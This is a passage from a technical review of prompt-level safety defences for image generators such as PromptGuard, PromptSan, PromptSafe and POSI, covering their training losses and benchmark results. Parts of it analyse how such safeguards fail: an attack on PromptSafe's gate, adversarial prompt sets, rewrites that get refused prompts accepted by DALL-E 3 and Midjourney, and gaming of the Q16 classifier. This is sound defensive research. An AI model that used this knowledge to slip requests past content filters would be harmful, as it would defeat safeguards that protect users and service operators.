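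COCO captions may also miss the requests that PromptGuard degrades most, because they mostly describe everyday scenes. PromptGuard defines political content to include ballot boxes and protests, and violent content to include weapons and wars. Since it attaches its vectors to every request, an illustrator working on an article about an election could receive a visibly altered picture, and the COCO score would hardly change.

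PromptGuard adds almost no time. An image took 1.39 seconds with it and 1.38 without. Yuan and colleagues describe it as 3.8 times faster than earlier content-moderation methods. That figure matches an average over four such methods. One of them, the output filter, was as fast as PromptGuard, and the other three took between 6.15 and 7.06 seconds.

### PromptSan-Suffix and its two classifiers

PromptGuard needs edited images as examples of safe output. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses classifiers instead, in two methods together called PromptSan. PromptSan-Modify changes the vectors of suspicious words in each request, while PromptSan-Suffix learns a fixed sequence of 20 vectors in advance and adds it to every request. The suffix idea comes from attacks on chat models, in which a short string added to a harmful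 question makes the model answer it. Here the suffix is meant to make a harmful request produce a harmless picture.

The suffix $S$ has to meet two conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[C_{\text{image}}(G([T;S]))\big]\le\gamma_{\text{image}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[C_{\text{text}}([T;S])\big]\le\gamma_{\text{text}}$$

$T$ is a harmful prompt, $[T;S]$ is the prompt followed by the suffix, and $G$ is the generator. $C_{\text{image}}$ estimates the probability that the generated image is harmful, and $C_{\text{text}}$ estimates the same for the encoded text. The average of each estimate over harmful prompts must stay below a chosen threshold $\gamma$. The text condition alone would have the same weakness as input filters.

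Training starts from random vectors. In each of 15 rounds, the program generates pictures from harmful prompts with the current suffix attached. It computes how strongly each of the 20 vectors affects the image classifier's output and selects the ten with the greatest effect. It then adjusts those ten for 100 steps to lower the text classifier's score.

The image classifier chooses which vectors to change, but the text classifier determines the direction of the change. The update could therefore lower the text score without making the image safer, by producing vectors that mislead the text classifier. Xie and colleagues saw signs of this when they combined their two methods. Applying PromptSan-Modify after the suffix worked much worse than the suffix alone, and they suggest that the suffix made the text classifier misclassify the original prompt.

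Even so, the suffix alone changed the images a great deal. Xie and colleagues ran the I2P prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted NudeNet's detections of eight body parts, including armpits, bellies and feet.

| Method | Body parts detected |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 without a defence | 659 |
| UCE | 371 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium setting | 369 |
| Concept Ablation | 98 |
| ESD-u | 79 |
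| MACE | 77 |
| PromptSan-Modify | 43 |
| PromptSan-Suffix | 38 |

All the existing methods in the table except Safe Latent Diffusion change the model's weights. The table counts detected parts, and one picture can contain several, so the 94% fall cannot be converted into an inappropriate probability or ranked against PromptGuard's 5.8%. The 94% figure also covers only nudity. For blood, violence and shocking content, Xie and colleagues show example pictures, and they acknowledge that the method works less well on violence.

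The count was lowest, at 38, when ten vectors were adjusted in each round. It was 136 with three, 99 with five and 81 with all 20. The researchers chose ten based on results from the same benchmark they used for the main comparison, so the figure of 38 is probably somewhat optimistic.

They also trained a prefix, which goes before the user's words. In CLIP's text encoder, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. A prefix can therefore alter the vectors of all the user's words, while a suffix can alter only the vectors that follow it, including those of the filler tokens at the end of the sequence, which the denoising network also uses. In practice, the difference was small, with 45 detections remaining with the prefix and 38 with the suffix.

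On harmless COCO captions, PromptSan scored 30.70 for CLIP similarity, within the five existing methods' range of 29.41 to 31.29. Its FID, which compares the overall statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, was 15.16. Lower is better, and MACE (13.42) and ESD-u (14.11) both did better. The comparison omits unprotected Stable Diffusion, so it doesn't show how much the defence reduces image quality. Xie and colleagues did not report the time per image or test their vectors on another generator.

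Xie and colleagues introduce PromptSan-Suffix's learned suffix after the first 20 of 100 denoising steps, because pictures lost fine texture and colour when it acted from the first step, and nudity remained when it acted only after 40. An operator who follows this setting needs control of the denoising process as well as the text encoder, which makes the method harder to install than it first appears.

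### How PromptSafe learns from text alone

Another problem with PromptGuard's edited images, according to Jing and colleagues, is that the vector learns from an ambiguous example when an edit is poor or doesn't fit the prompt. Their method, PromptSafe, replaces each pair of images with a pair of prompts and relies on the generator to link text to image.

GPT-4o first rewrites each unsafe prompt as a safe one with a similar meaning. The researchers keep a rewrite only if its CLIP similarity to the original is at least 0.7 and the picture Stable Diffusion 1.4 makes from it passes a safety classifier. This leaves 572 pairs. Both this classifier and the one that later judges the results come from *Unsafe Diffusion*, so the training examples already meet the test's standard of safety, which may favour PromptSafe in the comparison.

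During training, the network receives random noise and estimates it under different texts. Let $\epsilon^m$ be its estimate for the malicious prompt, $\epsilon^s$ its estimate for the safe rewrite and $\tilde\epsilon^m$ its estimate for the malicious prompt with the soft prompt attached. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tri}}=\max\big(0,\ \|\tilde\epsilon^m-\epsilon^s\|^2-\|\tilde\epsilon^m-\epsilon^m\|^2+M\big).$$

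The first term is the distance from the protected estimate to the safe one, and the second is its distance to the unsafe one. The margin $M$ sets how much closer the protected estimate must be to the safe estimate than to the unsafe one. If $M$ is 0.5, the distance to the safe estimate is 0.6 and the distance to the unsafe one is 0.4, the loss is 0.7 and training continues to move the vector. If the distances become 0.2 and 1.0, the expression inside the brackets is −0.3, so the loss is zero and this pair no longer changes the vector.

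A second loss protects harmless requests. The safe rewrites serve as examples of these, so the researchers need no separate images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bgn}}=\|\tilde\epsilon^s-\epsilon^s\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{tri}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{bgn}}$$

Here $\tilde\epsilon^s$ is the estimate for a safe rewrite with the soft prompt attached. Ideally, the soft prompt does not change this estimate. The weight λ again trades safety against fidelity. In one series of runs on sexual prompts, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.8 reduced the share of unsafe images from 66.5% to 1.0% but lowered the CLIP score from 26.33 to 20.34.

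Like PromptGuard, PromptSafe has one learned vector for each of four categories and uses all four together. It places them before the prompt, so they form a prefix rather than a suffix.

Jing and colleagues emphasise how little data PromptSafe needs. Its training texts take up 298 kilobytes, compared with 1,096 megabytes for PromptGuard's texts and images, and preparing them took 12 seconds instead of 1,400. The practical saving is modest, since 1,400 seconds is about 23 minutes and an operator prepares the data only once. The 12 seconds also appear to cover only the rewriting. Screening requires an image for each rewrite, and at the researchers' measured speed of 0.58 seconds per image, generating images for the 572 accepted rewrites alone would take more than five minutes.

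PromptSafe's average of 2.4% unsafe images in the table above is the lowest in the paper's comparison. The reported percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 201 images per category, so PromptSafe had 19 flagged images out of 804 and PromptGuard had 50. This is a clear advantage overall, but the two methods tied on sexual prompts, with four flagged images each.

PromptSafe also reduced the share of unsafe images from 14.5% to 2.0% on five I2P categories outside its training set, including hate, harassment and self-harm. PromptGuard reached 4.5%. These categories overlap in content with the violent, political and disturbing material PromptSafe was trained on, so this is a milder test of new harms than it appears from the category names.

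### Limiting the defence to risky requests

PromptGuard adds the same suffix to every request and relies on its training to keep the suffix from affecting harmless ones. PromptSan and PromptSafe first estimate whether a request is risky.

PromptSan-Suffix uses a small text classifier, working on features from the CLIP encoder, to check each prompt for categories of harmful content. If the classifier finds one, the operator's program attaches the suffix for that category. Otherwise the prompt goes to the generator unchanged. This preserves image quality for harmless requests, but a harmful request that the classifier misses gets no protection.

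The classifier can also choose the wrong category. Xie and colleagues don't test this case, but results for PromptGuard's single vectors suggest how harmful it could be. Its vector for disturbing content left 51.8% of the images from sexual prompts unsafe, compared with 12.0% for the right vector. A false alarm adds the suffix to a harmless prompt. In Xie and colleagues' example pictures, the harmless content remains.

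I2P is a demanding test for such a check because many of its prompts look innocent. The low number of detections suggests that the classifier caught most of the prompts that lead to nudity. For the remaining failures, the count doesn't distinguish prompts that the classifier missed from prompts on which the suffix didn't work, and an operator would need to fix these in different ways.

PromptSafe uses a gradual control, which Jing and colleagues call a gate. A network built on CLIP gives each prompt a toxicity score $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and the program multiplies the learned vector $\mathbf{v}^*$ by it:

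$$\mathbf{v}'=\gamma\,\mathbf{v}^*$$

The score sets the vector's strength, from almost nothing near 0 to almost full strength near 1. In tests, the gate correctly classified 99.1% of malicious prompts and 93.0% of harmless ones, with average scores of 0.99 and 0.07 respectively. An uncertain score may not produce a proportionate defence, because halving the vector doesn't necessarily halve its effect on the picture.

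PromptSafe's CLIP score on harmless COCO captions was 26.30 with the gate and 22.55 without it, against 26.56 for the unprotected model. The gate therefore prevents most of the damage to ordinary pictures, but a false alarm can lower the score sharply. If 7% of harmless requests received the full vector and the rest none, the average score would fall by about 0.28, close to the measured loss of 0.26. A small average loss can therefore include a large loss for the minority of users whose harmless requests the gate mistakes for dangerous ones.

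Those users may be more common in practice. The harmless captions used to train the gate came from the same COCO collection as those in the main test. CLIP score fell more on two other collections, by 0.65 on an earlier edition of COCO and 0.44 on T2I-Eval, though both losses were smaller than PromptGuard's 1.08 on each.

If the gate gives a harmful prompt a low score, the learned vector shrinks when it is needed. This rarely happened with ordinary malicious prompts, but Jing and colleagues found that an attack aimed at the gate weakened the whole defence.

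The gate adds almost no time. PromptSafe took 0.58 seconds per image, the same as the unprotected model, and PromptGuard took 0.59 on the same hardware. *SafeGuider* (2025) describes a related defence that scores the encoded prompt with a small classifier and, if the score indicates danger, runs a much slower search for a safer version of the encoded text. In the tests by Jing and colleagues, SafeGuider nearly matched PromptSafe on harmless captions, with a CLIP score of 26.27, but it left 8.3% of images from harmful prompts unsafe and took 6.25 seconds per image.

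### Moving the vectors to another generator

The learned vectors transfer well when the new generator has the same text encoder. Yuan and colleagues applied the vectors they had trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to version 1.5 without changing them. The average share of unsafe images fell from 39.1% to 5.5%, about the same as on version 1.4. Jing and colleagues also found that PromptSafe's vectors remained effective on version 1.5. This is an easy test, however, because versions 1.4 and 1.5 use the same frozen CLIP encoder and were both trained further from version 1.2.

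A different encoder causes two problems. First, version 1.4's encoder represents each token with 768 numbers, while the encoder of versions 2.0 and 2.1 uses 1,024, so a vector from one doesn't fit into the other without conversion. Second, even when the sizes match, a vector that lies near "clothed" in one encoder's vector space may not lie near anything recognisable in another's.

Like SDXL, Flux.1 has two encoders. One comes from CLIP and the other from T5, a language model of a different design. A vector that fits only the CLIP encoder leaves the T5 encoder to process the user's request without protection.

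Jing and colleagues tried the vectors they had learned on Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, and the effect weakened. Some protection against violent and political content remained, and the unsafe rate for sexual prompts on SDXL fell by more than 18%. One of SDXL's two encoders is the same CLIP model that version 1.4 uses, which probably explains part of this success. The vectors may work less well on a generator that shares no encoder with version 1.4.

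Retraining is more reliable, though it does not always restore the full effect. Yuan and colleagues trained new vectors against sexual content for SDXL and for DeepFloyd IF, which uses a T5 encoder, and reported results from the best of seven λ settings for each model.

| Generator | Without defence | With a newly trained vector |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 51.0% | 23.5% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 45.0% | 21.5% |

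On Stable Diffusion 1.4, a single vector against sexual content reduced the share of unsafe images from 71.2% to 12.0%, and to 3.5% at a higher λ. On SDXL, that higher λ left 42.5% of images unsafe, so an operator has to search for suitable settings again. PromptSafe did better, keeping unsafe rates very low when Jing and colleagues retrained it for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 and 2.1. However, these models are more closely related to version 1.4 than SDXL or DeepFloyd IF are.

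Yuan and colleagues accept this limitation. They argue that a company mainly wants strong protection for its own model and can train vectors for it. They also expect the approach to remain usable as long as generators have text encoders.

Changes outside the text encoder may matter too, because training passes gradients through the denoising network, which fits the vectors to that network as well. Shin and colleagues, who subtract a learned vector during generation, similarly had to extract a separate vector for each unlearned version of Stable Diffusion 1.4, although they saw some potential for transferring vectors between versions. A provider that retrains its model or removes concepts from it should therefore test its safety vectors again, even if the text encoder is the same.

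### What customers of a closed service can do

None of these methods is a black-box defence, because even after training, using the vectors requires access to the text encoder, as Zhang and colleagues point out for PromptGuard and PromptSafe. A provider such as Midjourney has this access and could install any of the three without its users noticing a new step. A customer who builds an app on a closed service can't install them, because the service accepts only text.

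An alternative is a learned safety prompt made of ordinary words. A program would try many phrases on a generator and, using only the returned pictures, keep the one that makes the widest range of requests safer. If that phrase also worked on several other generators, it would be universal in both senses, across requests and across generators. Searches of arXiv found no such defence. The closest is DiSCO, by Zhang and colleagues, which adds a text suffix and needs only the pictures, but searches for a new suffix for each request.

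One likely reason for the gap is the number of pictures needed. Without gradients, a customer would have to judge each phrase by its results. Testing 500 phrases on 200 prompts, at one picture per combination, would take 100,000 pictures, and checking for damage would take a similar number of harmless requests. Many services would also block many of the test prompts or suspend the account that sent them.

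It would be easier to find the phrase on an open model, where gradients can guide the choice of words, and then try it on closed ones. Xie and colleagues cite a similar approach in attacks on chat models, where Zou and colleagues found that adversarial text developed on small open language models also worked on larger proprietary ones. It is an open question whether a protective phrase would transfer between image generators in the same way.

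## A rewriter trained on the images its prompts produce (POSI)

POSI replaces each request with a new prompt in ordinary words, so a customer of a closed service can use it without access to the text encoder. Wu and colleagues presented it in June 2024 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They described it as the first universal black-box prompt optimiser for safe image generation, where "universal" means that one rewriter is used for many generators.

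POSI trains a language model in two stages. The model first learns to rewrite prompts by imitation, then improves by trial and error, using scores for the images that its prompts produce. Hao and colleagues had already used these two stages to train Promptist, a rewriter designed to produce images closer to what users wanted. Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025) compare the two systems in *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*. POSI added a reward for safer images.

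### Learning to rewrite by imitation

Imitation requires pairs of "toxic" and "clean" prompts, and no public collection of such pairs existed. Wu and colleagues wrote a few by hand and put them into an instruction for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model. They told the model to play "Granny Wolf", who enjoys making toxic prompts harmless, and to change only the words that have a negative effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo then rewrote 3,561 prompts from I2P.

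The handwritten examples treat a wide range of content as harmful. One changes "a bad apple" to "a normal apple", and another changes "the night of despair" to "the evening of happiness", although a picture of despair need not be unsafe. The examples therefore teach the rewriter to make prompts more cheerful as well as to remove dangerous content. The training data also contains no separate set of harmless prompts left unchanged, so the rewriter had little chance to learn when not to change a prompt.

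The rewriter is a version of LLaMA, an open language model from Meta, with 7 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts it to make GPT-3.5 Turbo's rewrites as probable as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{(p,p')}\big[\log \pi_\theta(p'\mid p)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the original prompt, $p'$ is its rewrite, and $\pi_\theta(p'\mid p)$ is the probability that the language model with parameters $\theta$ writes $p'$ given $p$. The researchers used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the model's original weights fixed. Three passes through the data took about one hour on one graphics processor.

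Wu and colleagues decided against using GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite users' requests because it has no access to the resulting images, and its prompts still often lead to inappropriate ones. They trained a smaller model instead, because training such a large one on image scores would have taken too long.

### Learning from image scores

The second stage uses 842 other I2P prompts. The language model rewrites a prompt, Stable Diffusion 1.4 makes ten images from the rewrite, and the average of their scores is the reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, then adjusts the language model. It makes a rewrite's wording more probable if the reward is higher than the predicted reward for that prompt, and less probable if it is lower. PPO also limits how much the probabilities can change in one update, because a few images that score well by chance could otherwise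 push the model far in the wrong direction.

One pass through the 842 prompts, at ten images each, produces 8,420 images and took about six hours on one GPU. That is far fewer than the 100,000 images estimated earlier for testing 500 fixed phrases. Training needs only the images' scores, so a customer could in principle run it on a closed service, though the service would probably refuse many of the prompts.

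The reward has three parts. The first scores safety with Q16, the classifier for inappropriate content:

$$S_{\text{toxic}}(p')=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G(p')}\big[-5f(x)+5\big]$$

$G(p')$ is the generator's output for the rewritten prompt, $x$ is one of its images, and $f(x)$ is Q16's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the image is inappropriate. Despite its name, the toxicity score is higher for safer images. It is 5 when $f(x) = 0$ and 0 when $f(x) = 1$. The researchers chose the factor of 5 because the reward fluctuated little when they used it.

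The second part measures how well the image matches the user's original prompt:

$$S_{\text{align}}(p,p')=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G(p')}\big[\min\big(0.31,\ \mathrm{CLIP}(p,x)\big)\big]$$

Unprotected Stable Diffusion scores about 0.3 for prompt alignment on I2P. The cap of 0.31 means the rewriter gains nothing by matching the original prompt more closely than that. Wu and colleagues found that rewarding very high alignment made the rewriter worse at removing inappropriate content and destabilised training.

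The third part is a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$:

$$R(p,p')=S_{\text{toxic}}+S_{\text{align}}-\beta\,\frac{\pi_\phi(p'\mid p)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(p'\mid p)},\qquad \beta=0.02$$

$\pi_\phi$ is the rewriter during reinforcement learning. Without such a penalty, it might discover meaningless strings of words that happen to earn high scores.

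### How the reward weighs safety against intent

The safety score counts for far more than alignment. Across the 300 I2P test prompts, Q16's mean confidence that an image was inappropriate fell from 0.40 to 0.22 with POSI. Using the unrounded figures, this fall is worth

$$5\times(0.4018-0.2176)\approx 0.92$$

in reward. The alignment score can never exceed 0.31, so the safety gain is worth about three times the whole alignment range.

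Some of that gain came from imitation during supervised fine-tuning, after which the mean confidence was 0.32. Reinforcement learning then lowered it by about 0.11, which raised the reward by 0.53, still 1.7 times the most that alignment can contribute.

In practice, the imbalance is greater, because two candidate rewrites rarely differ by the full 0.31 in alignment. Suppose one rewrite of a robbery scene keeps the robber and the shop, with a Q16 confidence of 0.30 and a CLIP score of 0.29. Another replaces the scene with a cat in a garden, with a confidence of 0.20 and a CLIP score of 0.15. Ignoring the drift penalty, the rewards are

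$$(-5\times0.30+5)+0.29=3.79 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (-5\times0.20+5)+0.15=4.15.$$

The garden gets a much higher reward, although the user asked for nothing like it. A fall of 0.062 in Q16's confidence offsets a complete loss of alignment. Even when a request is already fairly safe, lowering the confidence from 0.05 to 0.02 adds 0.15 to the reward, about half the alignment range.

The drift penalty might restrain the rewriter, but how strongly depends on whether it uses the probability ratio or the ratio's logarithm. Wu and colleagues describe it as a KL penalty, which normally uses the logarithm, but the formula in the May 2024 version of their paper uses the ratio itself. With that formula, the penalty cancels a gain of 0.92 once a rewrite has become 46 times as probable as it was after fine-tuning. With the logarithm, the rewrite would have to become about $10^{20}$ times as probable.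 A 40-token rewrite would reach that figure if each token became about three times as probable, so the logarithmic penalty still sets a limit, but a much looser one.

Either way, the penalty keeps the rewriter close to the fine-tuned model rather than to the user's request, so it preserves the user's intent only to the extent that GPT-3.5 Turbo's rewrites did.

Increasing the weight on alignment would create another problem, because the alignment score compares the image with the original prompt, including any harmful part. If a user asks for a bloody corpse on a beach, an image with the corpse will usually match the prompt better than one with an empty beach. A high weight would therefore reward keeping the corpse, which may be why high alignment interfered with the safety training. A better score would compare the image only with the harmless part of the request, but this would require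 identifying that part first.

### What the rewritten prompts keep and lose

The paper's appendix includes some careful rewrites. "Ultra detailed red mouth screaming" becomes "vibrant red mouth expressing joy", which keeps the subject but reverses the emotion. A grizzly bear with a minigun becomes a "gentle bear" with a toy. In a request for terrifying aliens watching a human ballet, the aliens become "mysterious figures", but their robes and the style of Edgar Degas remain.

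Other rewrites lose much more of the original prompt. A detailed description of a wine bottle and a skull made of smoke becomes "Beautiful wine bottle with a unique design, inspired by a fairytale", which drops the skull, the smoke, the table and the artist's name. A request for a photorealistic painting of a disturbing, creepy person becomes "Soaring into enlightenment, charcoal drawing, sketch". A woman crying beside her dead husband, a knight, becomes a woman embracing her "knight companion", which someone illustrating a story about grief could not use.

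Wu and colleagues present these examples as successes, so other rewrites are probably worse. The examples fit the incentives in the reward but don't show that it caused the losses, since some of the handwritten training pairs already replaced sadness with happiness. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare rewrites from before and after reinforcement learning, or retrain with a factor smaller than 5. Jeon and colleagues later used the same two classifiers in a reward with $1-f$ in place of $-5f+5$ and an adjustable weight on alignment.

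### Results on Stable Diffusion

The main test used 50 prompts from each of six I2P categories (all but hate) and 30 template prompts from *Unsafe Diffusion*. The template prompts, which insert various phrases into a fixed sentence, are especially likely to produce inappropriate images. Wu and colleagues generated ten images per prompt and measured the inappropriate probability with two sets of classifiers.

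| Generator | Prompts | Q16 and NudeNet, without POSI | Q16 and NudeNet, with POSI | Multi-Headed classifier, without POSI | Multi-Headed classifier, with POSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 300 from I2P | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 30 from a template | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 300 from I2P | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 30 from a template | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
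| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 300 from I2P | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 30 from a template | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.28 |

On version 1.4, POSI roughly halved the rate for I2P prompts and cut it by almost two thirds for template prompts. Without retraining, it did nearly as well on version 2.0, which has a different text encoder. This is good evidence that the rewriter did not depend on quirks of version 1.4, but all three generators belong to the same family. The researchers report no such rates for SDXL or for another developer's generator.

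Q16 is used both to train POSI and to test it, which could inflate the results. Reinforcement learning favours any change that lowers Q16's score, including changes of style or colour that mislead the classifier without making the image safer. The reward did not use the Multi-Headed classifier. Measured with that classifier, POSI reduced the I2P rate on version 1.4 by 48%, compared with 51% when measured with Q16 and NudeNet. If POSI had mostly been exploiting weaknesses specific to Q16, the gap should be larger. POSI could still have exploited weaknesses that Q16 and the Multi-Headed classifier share because both use CLIP.

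The results from the two sets of classifiers differ much more for violent prompts. Q16 and NudeNet measured a fall from 0.43 to 0.17, while the Multi-Headed classifier measured a fall from 0.27 to 0.20. The Multi-Headed classifier is weak on violence, so its figure doesn't prove that Q16 overstated the improvement. Human judgements would therefore be most useful for this category, but Wu and colleagues collected none.

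The 300 test prompts are also closely related to the training prompts. The three sets of 3,561, 842 and 300 prompts add up to 4,703, the whole of I2P, so POSI trained on every I2P prompt outside the test set. The researchers do not mention checking for near-duplicates. The strong results on the template prompts, which come from outside I2P, are reassuring, but 30 similar sentences are a small sample.

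### What reinforcement learning adds

Wu and colleagues also tested the rewriter after training it by imitation alone. The figures below are for the I2P prompts, with Q16 and NudeNet as the classifiers.

| Generator | No rewriting | Supervised fine-tuning only | Full POSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

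On each generator, reinforcement learning contributed more than half of the total reduction. It helped on versions 2.0 and 2.1 even though every training image came from version 1.4, so the rewriter seems to have learned something general about which wordings lead to inappropriate images.

The test does not show that training a rewriter on images works better than giving a capable language model good instructions. The middle column gives results for a small model imitating GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the researchers did not report a rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo's own rewrites. A stronger model might also have removed more of the harmful content.

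### Combining POSI with other defences

An operator can use POSI together with a defence inside the generator, since POSI changes only the prompt. Wu and colleagues combined it with a negative prompt, with four settings of Safe Latent Diffusion, and with Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which fine-tunes the generator to suppress named concepts. These are the inappropriate probabilities by Q16 and NudeNet on version 1.4:

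| Defence | I2P, defence alone | I2P, with POSI | Template, defence alone | Template, with POSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Negative prompt | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| ESD | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, weak | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
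| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

On I2P prompts, POSI alone did slightly better than the negative prompt, matched ESD and did worse than the two strongest settings of Safe Latent Diffusion. Its advantage was clearer on template prompts, where only the maximum setting of Safe Latent Diffusion matched it. However, a customer who can send only text can't use any of these alternatives, except possibly the negative prompt.

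Adding POSI to the negative prompt halved the I2P rate again, to 0.13. The two probably remove different things, since a negative prompt steers the model away from the terms it lists, while POSI can remove a mood or subject that isn't on the list.

Adding POSI to ESD brought no overall gain on I2P. It lowered the rate for violence from 0.24 to 0.18 but raised the rate for harassment from 0.22 to 0.31, and the average stayed at 0.24. On template prompts, ESD alone had barely worked. Adding POSI lowered the rate to 0.32, but this was still higher than the 0.26 for POSI on the unmodified generator. By these figures, an operator who already uses POSI would gain nothing from adding ESD.

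The benefit of POSI can disappear with stronger guidance. On version 2.0, the maximum setting of Safe Latent Diffusion had an I2P rate of 0.05 alone and 0.06 with POSI, as measured by the Multi-Headed classifier. The rate for illegal activity rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and it also rose on versions 1.4 and 2.1. This may be because Safe Latent Diffusion adjusts its strength to the request and so intervenes less once POSI has made the wording look innocent. The illegal activity category has only 50 prompts, so the rises there could also be partly chance.

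### Text alignment

When Wu and colleagues added POSI to the guidance-based methods, the BLIP score for text alignment fell by 12% on average. They call this drop marginal, and in the abstract they claim "no significant impact on text alignment". That is generous, because unrelated image-text pairs normally have similarity scores above zero, so a 12% fall in the raw score can be a larger share of the range between unrelated and well-matched pairs.

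Some of the loss is desirable, but the BLIP score doesn't show whether an image is missing a weapon or a table. It is also of little use for judging the examples above, in which the rewriter removed a skull or a creepy person that many operators would have allowed.

With ESD, the BLIP score rose slightly after rewriting. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning had damaged the generator's ability to follow prompts and that POSI may repair some of this damage. They did not test that explanation.

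The May 2024 version of the paper, including its appendices, contains no tests with harmless requests or adversarial prompts. The appendices give example prompts, results for other versions of Stable Diffusion, the instruction given to GPT-3.5 Turbo and the computing time. Jeon and colleagues argue that a rewriter that never sees an image may change prompts that already produce safe images, and Wu and colleagues report no measurements that could answer this objection.

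### The evidence from DALL-E 3 and Midjourney

To test POSI on closed services, Wu and colleagues wrote 20 prompts that both DALL-E 3 and Midjourney refused. After POSI rewrote them, DALL-E 3 accepted 18 and Midjourney accepted 19.

These figures show that POSI can get images from services that refused the original prompts, which is useful to someone whose harmless request contained a word that triggered a filter. They don't measure a reduction in unsafe images, because the services produced no images for these prompts before rewriting. They also don't establish that the new images were safe, because a successful attack on the services' filters would also get refused prompts accepted. A rewriter that replaced every request with the same harmless prompt would probably score 20 out of 20, because the score doesn't measure whether the image matches the request.

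The sample is also small. Eighteen successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true acceptance rate between about 68% and 99%. The paper also includes five before-and-after pairs of images from each service, which show that the method can work there but not how often. The researchers say they could not run many of the I2P and template prompts because the services refuse them. They leave collecting suitable prompts to future work.

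### How POSI scores in later papers

Yuan and colleagues ran the missing tests. They trained a POSI rewriter by following its official instructions and compared it with their own method, PromptGuard, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used two automatic judges to count the unsafe images.

| Prompts | Multi-Headed classifier, no defence | Multi-Headed classifier, POSI | LlavaGuard, no defence | LlavaGuard, POSI |
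|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 71.2% | 45.2% | 72.2% | 46.2% |
| Violent | 30.0% | 18.5% | 43.7% | 24.5% |
| Political | 36.2% | 34.7% | 21.8% | 12.8% |
| Disturbing | 19.5% | 13.2% | 16.2% | 7.2% |
| Average of these four | 39.2% | 27.9% | 38.5% | 22.7% |
| Average of three adversarial sets | 60.5% | 28.6% | 63.3% | 31.5% |

On the four ordinary categories, POSI reduced the average by 29% as measured by the Multi-Headed classifier and by 41% as measured by LlavaGuard. Both reductions are smaller than the 48% measured with the Multi-Headed classifier in the original I2P test. With that classifier, the reduction for sexual prompts was 37%, compared with 60% in the original test, and the reduction for political prompts was only 4%.

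Several differences between the tests could account for this. Yuan and colleagues took their sexual prompts from NSFW-200 rather than I2P, and POSI had no training on that set. The political category has no counterpart in I2P, and Q16 is unlikely to flag a ballot box or a protest. Yuan and colleagues also had an interest in showing that PromptGuard was better, though nothing suggests that they trained POSI carelessly. Another difference probably helped POSI. The violent, political and disturbing prompts came from I2P, and if Yuan and colleagues used POSI's original training data, it would already have been trained on most of them.

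POSI does better on adversarial prompts than on ordinary ones. It reduced the unsafe share from 82.9% to 29.2% on prompts from MMA-Diffusion, an attack that uses invented words. On prompts from the two versions of SneakyPrompt, the share fell from 52.3% to 31.7% with natural words and from 46.2% to 25.1% with invented ones. Rewriting may help here because the rewriter is likely to drop or replace strings that have meaning for the generator's text encoder but not in English. These prompts were not designed to defeat POSI, though, and an attacker who can repeatedly try prompts against the rewriter is harder to stop.

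POSI lowered the CLIP score on harmless COCO captions from 26.52 to 25.00. PromptGuard lowered it to 25.96, about a third as much, and of the eight defences compared, only the two settings of Safe Latent Diffusion lowered it more than POSI. One would expect this loss from a rewriter whose training included no harmless captions. LPIPS, which measures visible difference from a reference photograph, hardly changed, from 0.637 to 0.643. POSI also increased generation time from 1.38 to 6.15 seconds per image, because the language model has to write a new prompt first.

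Jeon and colleagues also compare their method with POSI, but their POSI results match those of Wu and colleagues exactly in every category. This suggests that Jeon and colleagues copied the results from the original paper, so the comparison does not count as a second replication. They do add an exact BLIP score of 0.2301 for POSI on version 1.4.

*Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) includes a baseline named Zeroshot-POSI, which replaces POSI's trained rewriter with GPT-4o-mini, given a written instruction and no fine-tuning. The stated reason is that the original implementation is not publicly available. That conflicts with the code address in POSI's abstract and with the retraining by Yuan and colleagues, unless only the finished weights were missing. The substitute is also instructed to return harmless prompts "unchanged, character-for-character",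 a rule that POSI never learned. Its scores therefore don't measure the value of POSI's training on images.

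## Rewriting by an instructed language model (VALOR and commercial services)

POSI needed thousands of prompts and images for training. General language models can already paraphrase, so an operator can instead send each request to one with an instruction describing what to remove. Researchers call this zero-shot rewriting because the model is not trained for the task. The operator can change the policy by editing the instruction.

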